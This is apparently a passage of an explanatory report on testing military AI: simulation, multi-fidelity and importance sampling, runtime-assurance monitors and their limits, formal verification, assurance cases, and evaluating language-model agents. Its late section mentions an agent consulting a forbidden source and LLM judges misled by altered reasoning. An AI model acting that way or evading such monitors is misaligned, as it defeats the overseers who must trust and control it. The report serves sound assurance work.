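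A search for failures in simulation also finds false failures caused by simulator errors. Suppose a system fails in 0.1 per cent of real conditions, and simulator errors make it appear to fail in another 1 per cent. About ten in every eleven failures in the simulation are then false. Testers can identify the false ones by repeating the worst cases on a test range, if the range can reproduce them. They have no equivalent way to find the real failures that the simulator leaves out.

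In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense envisages examining trillions of scenarios in simulations that run faster than real time. It also warns that some decision-making software may be optimised to run only in real time. At that speed, one trillion ten-minute missions would take 19 million years of computer time. Mullins proposes training a faster surrogate to imitate the vehicle's software and using it in the search. The surrogate may behave well where the original fails, so testers would need to repeat the important results with the original. Even then, they would see only the failures that the surrogate led them to.

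### Mixing cheap and expensive tests

Testers often have several simulators and several kinds of live test, which differ in cost and in fidelity (how accurately they represent the real system and its surroundings). *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating all the results, from the developer's first checks to the final field trial, as one body of evidence.

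One obstacle is that developers and government testers work separately, and developers' data are often proprietary. Seif and colleagues suggest that developers share summaries instead of the data. In their example, a network detects people and vehicles in drone video, and a map of its errors shows that most occur near the edges of the picture. A government tester could use that map to plan flights without seeing any of the training data.

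A related project turned the idea into a test plan. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested YOLOv8, an object detector, on simulated video from a car driving through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain and working with a quarter of the view blocked. For each requirement, the plan tracks P, the probability that the system meets it, and measures the remaining uncertainty by its entropy:

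H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

Entropy, H, is 1 when P is 50 per cent and 0 when the tester is certain either way. The plan chooses each test to reduce uncertainty at low cost, then updates P using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Testing stops when H falls below 0.01, at which point the tester is at least 99.91 per cent sure either that the system meets the requirement or that it does not.

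Seif and colleagues report that this cut the cost of testing by 41 per cent and explored more of the available simulations. Their presentation gives no baseline for the saving, so the figure is a poor guide to what a military programme might save. One requirement was that the detector's average confidence in its vehicle predictions exceed 80 per cent. A detector could meet this requirement and still be unreliable, because a network can be confident when it is wrong and a high average can hide conditions in which it performs poorly.

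Such a plan can update P enough to end testing without a live test. Suppose a system that meets the requirement has a 90 per cent chance of passing a cheap simulated test, and one that doesn't has a 30 per cent chance. Each pass then triples the odds that the system meets the requirement. Starting from even odds, seven passes in a row raise them to 2,187 to 1, which is enough to stop.

But this assumes that the seven results are independent. If the simulator draws rain badly, it does so all seven times, and the later passes add very little evidence. Seif and colleagues reduce this risk by distinguishing the probability of meeting a requirement in each simulation from the probability of meeting it in service. Someone still has to decide how closely the two are related, and there may be little evidence for a new weapon.

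### Simulate, then fly

The Department of Defense's September guidebook recommends a test cycle that is a less formal version of the same approach. Testers use a few accurate tests to check large batches of simulated ones run under identical conditions. The department advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the averages, and it usually attributes a mismatch to the simulation.

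But a mismatch can also come from a control network that amplifies small simulator errors, or from chance. If a simulator correctly predicts 90 per cent success, ten flights will produce seven or fewer successes about 7 per cent of the time. Agreement is also weak evidence, because ten successes out of ten are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

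The department and the designers of RAPT both prefer to fly live tests where the result is in doubt. Such tests help locate the system's limits, but they are a weak check on the simulator. If the simulator predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, anything from two to eight successes in ten flights would be unremarkable. Two or more failures in ten would be strong evidence that something is wrong if the simulator predicts 99 per cent, because that would happen by chance in only about one in 230 sets of ten flights.

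Testers therefore have good reason to reserve some flights for conditions that the simulator rates as easy, preferably chosen at random. These flights are also the only ones likely to reveal a failure that the simulation missed. A programme with only ten flights may not have enough for both kinds.

### Turning hard tests into a failure rate

A search finds failures but does not show how often they will occur in service. Importance sampling can estimate that rate. Testers run dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then give those results less weight to compensate.

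For example, suppose snow with a low sun occurs on one mission in 1,000. The network fails on 40 per cent of those missions and never on any others, so its true failure rate is 0.04 per cent. A thousand ordinary missions would probably include no failures.

The tester instead tosses a coin before each simulated mission, to choose between snow with a low sun and everything else. The snowy missions now make up half of the tests instead of one in 1,000, so each of their results has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Each of the other results has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. A thousand tests include about 500 snowy missions and 200 failures, and the estimated failure rate is

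(200 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04 per cent.

The standard error is about 0.0025 percentage points. Ordinary random testing would need some 625,000 missions to match it.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this idea to a real automated car on test tracks. They surrounded it with virtual traffic and trained the virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They then weighted the results using data on how people drive in ordinary traffic. The method estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have.

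Military testers have nothing comparable to those traffic data for a future war, but they can still use their test results if the proportions of conditions change. If snow with a low sun turns out to occur on one mission in 20, they can recalculate the failure rate as 2 per cent without repeating any tests.

The small standard error can also be badly misleading. The tester saw no failures in about 500 missions run in other conditions, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in those conditions, 15 times the overall estimate. A single failure in those missions would have raised the overall estimate from 0.04 to 0.24 per cent. The method gives a trustworthy rate only when the tester already knows which conditions cause most of the failures. An adaptive search can help identify those conditions, but the estimated rate will not account for any failure region the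 search misses.

### Recording how the system decides

Every test described so far produces a score. Sparrow and colleagues objected to judging systems by outcomes alone. In 2018 they proposed that testers also record what happens inside the system, separating perception (what is there), reasoning (what it means) and selection (what to do about it).

In one of their examples, a radar alerts a human operator to threats, but the operator keeps missing one type. The radar may not be detecting it, the software may be classifying it wrongly or giving no clear alert, or the operator may be overlooking a clear alert. Each fault needs a different repair, as with the Uber crash.

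Testers can also shrink a factor space by recording the results of each stage of a task separately. Suppose fog affects only whether a vehicle sees a pedestrian, and speed affects only whether it brakes in time once it has. With ten levels of each factor, testing the whole system takes 100 combinations, but testing the two stages separately takes 20 conditions. The tester then multiplies the two success rates to predict the result for each combination. This fails if the stages affect each other. For instance, fog might delay detection without preventing it, leaving the vehicle less room to brake.

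Internal measurements can also reveal near misses. A hundred flights without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 3 per cent. Suppose testers also recorded how far the drone stayed from the nearest obstacle, and the distances averaged 20 metres with a standard deviation of 5. If those distances follow a normal distribution, a collision is four standard deviations from the average and has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. That is a much stronger result, but it depends on the shape of the distribution at distances much shorter than any in the test. If the drone occasionally fails to see an obstacle at all, the distances it usually keeps won't reveal that risk.

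Sparrow and colleagues expected the recording itself to be difficult. An autonomous system's internal description of the world may look nothing like a human's, so testers need to translate it before comparing it with the truth. They also need to know which errors matter. A description can be accurate and still inadequate, as when it includes how much grip a vehicle's wheels have but not that the temperature has fallen below freezing. On small vehicles, the recording instruments would have to fit within tight limits on size, weight and power.

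Seven years later, the Department of Defense included the idea in its September guidebook under the name "cognitive instrumentation". The Department hopes such records will help testers tell coding errors from poor algorithms, inadequate training data and faulty sensors. But it still calls the method "emerging", says resources for it are lacking, and warns that the volume of data may overwhelm testers and that the data may not explain what an AI component did.

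A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands is even harder to test, because it has no labelled point where perception ends and reasoning begins. Testers can record the output of every unit, but they would have millions of numbers and no agreed way to tell which represent the pedestrian.

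## Can limits on the system make up for conditions that were never tested?

Under several proposals for military AI, if testers cannot find every failure, designers can limit the damage that failures do, and commanders can limit where the system operates. Engineers follow the same logic when they fit a relief valve to a boiler without predicting every fault that could raise the pressure. Such limits work well when ordinary equipment can measure the danger, such as flying too low, but they help much less when the danger is that a network has misread a scene.

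### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Runtime assurance pairs a neural network with a simpler, more dependable controller. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook describes a monitor that selects in real time which one's output to use. The system uses the network most of the time because it performs better on average, and switches to the simpler controller when the monitor flags the network as unreliable.

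Suppose a network flies a drone at v = 20 metres a second, and the drone can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor and switch take t = 0.5 seconds to act, the drone stops within

vt + v²/2a = 10 + 40 = 50 metres.

A rangefinder that triggers the brakes 50 metres from any stationary obstacle will stop the drone in time, whatever the network commands. Testers need evidence about the rangefinder, the brakes and the delay, which are all conventional engineering, but almost none about the network. The method therefore works even if the control policy is chaotic and nobody can predict the drone's path. The filter that kept the X-62A within its safety limits works on a similar principle.

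### Can the monitor tell when the network is wrong?

A rangefinder can't tell that a network has missed a truck. For failures like this, the monitor has to judge the network itself, and the Department of Defense suggests four questions it might check:

- Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown in training?
- Is the input outside the range of the data used to develop the network?
- Is the output outside the range seen in training?
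- Would a very small change in the input change the output?

Each check would catch some failures, but none directly shows whether the network is wrong. Madan and colleagues found errors well within the camera and lighting ranges used in training, so the first two checks could easily miss them. A wrong "no vehicle" would look like an ordinary output. The last check would catch a detection that flickers, but not a network that is consistently wrong, as at the blind sun angles. It would also flag some correct answers.

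False alarms matter because the fallback can fail too. If the network fails on a share p of missions, the monitor catches a share c of those failures and wrongly intervenes on a share a of the other missions, and the fallback fails on a share q of the missions it takes over, the overall failure rate is

p(1 − c) + pcq + (1 − p)aq.

With p = 1 per cent, c = 90 per cent, and a and q both 5 per cent, the failure rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Most of the remaining failures come from false alarms. If the monitor wrongly intervenes on 20 per cent of missions instead, the failure rate rises to 1.1 per cent, and the system would do slightly better without a monitor.

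### Does a monitor reduce the evidence needed?

The Department of Defense says in its September 2025 guidebook that "the strength of evidence required for certification is relaxed" when a system has a validated runtime assurance manager. It reasons that testers then only have to show that the system stays within defined risk tolerances, because the manager intervenes when conditions fall outside them.

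The monitor is hard to validate. Suppose a network fails on one mission in 1,000, and its developer says the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of those failures. If that is true and the fallback never fails, the complete system fails on at most one mission in 10,000. To support the 90 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor must catch 29 out of 29 network failures in testing. Collecting that many failures at random takes about 29,000 missions. Showing directly that the complete system fails less than once in 10,000 missions takes about 30,000 missions without a failure, so the monitor saves almost no testing.

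Testers could collect failures faster with an adaptive search, but then the 90 per cent figure would apply only to the kinds of failure the search finds. If the search and the monitor both look for unfamiliar inputs, both may miss failures on familiar ones.

The department's claim is therefore sound for limits like the 50-metre rule, where most of the evidence comes from physics. It is doubtful for monitors that have to recognise a perception network's mistakes, and the department gives no figures for how often they succeed. Elsewhere in the September guidebook, the department calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time a "significant challenge" and says runtime assurance adds verification work. Tate and Sparrow had already warned in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a monitor is one more module to verify, and that a "kill switch" that depends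 on such a monitor may compete with the mission software for power and computing.

### What happens after the switch

According to the February guidebook, testers also have to verify that the system switches to the fallback and back in time, and that the fallback performs the mission adequately. They have to check that the parts don't interact harmfully and that there is enough power and cooling to run them all. The Department of Defense warns that finding the cause of a failure, or establishing the system's worst behaviour, may be harder than with the network alone.

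Switching between two controllers can be dangerous even when each is sound. If a network steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, a monitor that keeps alternating between them could send the drone into the trunk. Designers can make the monitor wait for a clear margin of safety before it returns control to the network, but then the drone spends longer under the less capable fallback.

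A fallback also has to suit the mission. A supply truck can stop safely on a training ground, but if it stops under fire it becomes an easy target. A missile a few seconds from impact may have no safe fallback. If the fallback is to abandon the mission, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate wastes about one mission in 20. An enemy who discovers that smoke triggers the monitor can use it to make the system abandon many more.

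Human operators are an obvious fallback, but they take time to respond. If the drone's operator needs five seconds to take over, the stopping distance grows from 50 to 140 metres. Richard and colleagues cite human-factors research in which people who were only monitoring a system noticed failures later and needed time to work out what was happening. More automation improved routine performance but made recovery worse when the automation failed. Sifakis (2023), in *Testing System Intelligence*, points out that a human may also override an automated driver at the wrong moment in an emergency.

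### Proof instead of sampling

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. A successful proof covers every point in a region, including the points between tests, without assuming smoothness.

The blind sun angles make a simple example. Let r(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, a rule that many networks use in their units. Suppose a network detects a vehicle whenever this score is above zero, where x is the sun angle in degrees:

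s(x) = 10 − 8[r(x − 60) − 2r(x − 63) + r(x − 66)]

Tests at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180° all give a score of 10. But the formula has only three units, and the analyst can calculate from the weights that they bend the curve at 60°, 63° and 66°. The score follows a straight line between bends, so its lowest value on each stretch must be at one end. Calculating the score at 0°, 60°, 63°, 66° and 180° is therefore enough to find the lowest score in the whole range. The score at 63° is −14, so the network fails there, which the five tests missed.

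Real networks have far more units, each of which can be on or off. The network is linear for any one pattern of these states, and standard methods can find its lowest output for that pattern. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A practical verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups, for instance by proving that a unit stays off throughout the region.

Guy Katz and others did this in 2017 for networks of that size. They studied 45 networks trained to replace a very large lookup table in a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs were the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its output was either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

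One property was that the network must never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Katz and others proved this for 42 of the networks, over continuous ranges of distance, angle and speed. Proofs took from a few minutes to about two days per network, depending on the property. Their program found inputs that violated some other properties, and it ran out of time on a few.

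These proofs concern the network's advice at a single moment. They do not show that two aircraft following the advice will avoid each other, because that also depends on sensor errors, how the aircraft respond and what the network advises next. Still, the proofs contradict Sifakis's 2023 view that neural networks can be validated only empirically.

Later tools, many of which run on graphics processors, have cut the time for most of the ACAS Xu checks to seconds and proved some properties of image networks with millions of weights. But in September 2025 the Department of Defense warned that formal verification can become very expensive for large, complex systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world.

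### Why images are harder

For ACAS Xu, "straight ahead" is a range of angles, but no range of pixel values defines "a truck in fog." A formula that picked out every image of a truck would itself be a perfect truck detector. Sifakis similarly argues that nobody can formally state the correct answer for every image of a cat or dog, so a test of whether a system can tell them apart needs a human judge.

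For image networks, verifiers therefore usually prove the easier claim that the label on one particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof can succeed even if the label is wrong, and it covers only images within that small amount of the original. If a truck turns a few degrees, many pixels may change by much more.

Fog is more promising because physics describes how it changes an image. Given a clear picture and the distance to everything in it, an engineer can write a formula for the image at every fog density, and a verifier could in principle check the network on all of those images. That would cover the untested fog levels for that scene. Testers would still have to sample scenes, and a retrained network would need a new proof.

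### Approving fewer conditions

Commanders can also approve a system only for conditions where there is good evidence that it works, such as finding vehicles in desert by day. If ten factors have five levels each, limiting each factor to three levels cuts the number of combinations from about 9.8 million to 59,049. The limits can cover time as well as place. US policy requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time frame that fits the commander's intent, or else stop or seek further orders.

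A narrow operating envelope also helps meet one of Tate and Sparrow's conditions for using design of experiments (DOE), that not too many factors matter. It does little to meet another, that performance varies smoothly, because a blind band around 63° has equally sharp edges in an envelope that runs from 45° to 90°.

Narrow limits can make a system much less useful. Suppose each of ten factors stays within its approved range on 90 per cent of missions. If the factors vary independently, all ten are within range on only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of missions. The loss would be smaller if the factors were related, as cloud and light are, but an enemy who knew the limits would try to fight outside them. The armed forces may also need a system in conditions it was not designed for. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a vehicle designed for well-marked American roads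 that is then needed in Britain, where traffic drives on the left, or on roads with no markings.

Task-based certification is meant to reduce this drawback by widening approval in stages. In the September guidebook, the department compares it to how human operators earn qualifications as they train. A drone might first receive approval to survey a road, then to follow a vehicle, and later to do either at night. The department expects this to get useful capabilities into service sooner, but warns that realistic scenarios and good measures of success take time and money to develop.

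Each time testers extend the limits, they must decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Even if a drone has completed 300 desert missions without a failure, they need separate evidence for forest missions unless they have reason to think the desert results carry over. Test pilots also extend an aircraft's limits in small steps, but vibration or sluggish controls often warn them before they go too far, whereas a network may fail at the next step without warning.

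Commanders may also be tempted to ignore the limits. In one of the department's examples, an autonomous system could save lives in an operation that is about to start, but it has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways. The department does not say whether commanders should use it.

### Putting the argument together

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why that evidence supports the claim. For the drone with the rangefinder, the case might run as follows:

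| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rangefinder detects obstacles at 50 metres | Measurements in dust, rain and sunlight | Thin wires reflect too little light |
| The switch acts within half a second | Timing tests under full computer load | A software update slows it |
| The brakes stop the drone in 40 metres | Flight tests with the heaviest load | A strong tailwind |

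The Department of Defense recommends recording possible objections, like those in the last column, and their answers. It acknowledges that judging confidence in the whole case is difficult. If each of the three claims has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15 per cent, not counting hazards the table leaves out.

For a perception network, the case would also need a step such as "results at 45° and 90° apply to the angles between them". Writing this assumption down lets a reviewer ask for evidence that it is true. Richard and colleagues think this connecting argument is the weak point for agents built on language models. They warn that a programme can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the same behaviour in service.

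Tate and Sparrow suggest that the evidence may need to include a system's whole test history, so that reviewers can see its failures disappear as it improves. They would trust a system to the extent that it has withstood people's best efforts to show that it is undependable. This helps guard against easy tests, but it depends on how skilled those people are, and retraining may bring back a failure that an earlier version had overcome.

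### Testing after the system is in service

Some failures are too rare to find before a system enters service. A fleet that flies 1,000 missions a week would encounter a failure that occurs once in 1,000 missions about once a week, under real conditions. In its September guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends continued monitoring and regular tests in realistic scenarios, with "red teams" that try to make the fielded system fail. Finding failures this way costs money, can disrupt operations, and means that users may encounter some failures before testers do.

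Someone also has to notice the failures. A crash is obvious, but a drone might miss a truck without anyone ever finding out. One indirect method is to look for drift, a fall in performance as the world changes, by comparing recent inputs with the data used to develop and test the network. The Department of Defense notes that this may require recording inputs and outputs that the mission doesn't need. The comparison would probably reveal the first snowfall of winter, but it could miss a new camouflage pattern that changes only a small part of each image. It can also flag harmless changes.

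Peacetime monitoring can't collect data on how a system performs in war. Once a war starts, the enemy may change tactics before testers have enough results to learn from.

Developers may also update the network in service. Tate and Sparrow quoted the US directive on autonomous weapons then in force, which required tests after any later change to check that critical safety features had not degraded and to identify new operating states or changes in how the system moves between states. The requirement to identify new states suits software with a written list of them, but retraining can alter millions of weights without adding a state to any list. Tate and Sparrow wrote that nobody yet knew in general how much testing would be enough.

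### Narrower claims about agents

Richard and colleagues identified eight assumptions in established tests, and language-model agents that help run military operations weaken all of them. The researchers still think testers could support four kinds of narrower claim in 2026, if the methods mature.

The first is that an agent is fit for a particular role in stated circumstances, such as advising on supply routes during an exercise. The idea comes from automated driving, where developers state the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car. Richard and colleagues think testers could adapt it to command and control if they can deal with conditions that are harder to describe in advance and an enemy who is trying to disrupt the system.

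Testers could also show that they can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. For example, an agent might recommend the right route after consulting a forbidden source. Checking every step by hand is slow, so researchers use other language models as judges. In one benchmark, however, no judge did well on every type of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased false positives by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore and sort results rather than to certify a system.

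A third claim is that software checks certain actions against fixed rules before they take effect. A rule might block any order to move a ship unless a named officer has approved it. Like the drone's 50-metre limit, this check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the action. The check cannot establish that an approved order is wise. Richard and colleagues also note that a mission goal in ordinary language is usually too vague to prove.

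Finally, testers could measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies by repeating a task with the same software, tools and starting memory. Later behaviour outside that range would suggest that the agent has changed. This can take many runs. If an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 trials, the 95 per cent margin of error is about eight percentage points, and reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent takes roughly 1,100 runs before the change and 1,100 after. Richard and colleagues cite work in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

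Many of the methods behind these claims are still at the preprint stage, and nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions.

### Giving evidence an expiry date

Richard and colleagues also propose that test evidence should expire under stated conditions, and that someone should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The decision to field an agent would then be ongoing. For example, an approval might lapse when the agent gains a new data source or when its success rate on a standard set of tasks falls below 75 per cent.

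To detect gradual changes, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original memory, and give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded agent receives. Differences between the two agents' outputs would show how far the fielded agent had moved from the one they tested. A frozen copy is useful because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, however, since the fielded agent may have learned something useful.

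Richard and colleagues do not specify how large a change should trigger new tests or make commanders withdraw the agent. Expiry rules will be hard to enforce during an operation unless the staff can still do the work without the agent.
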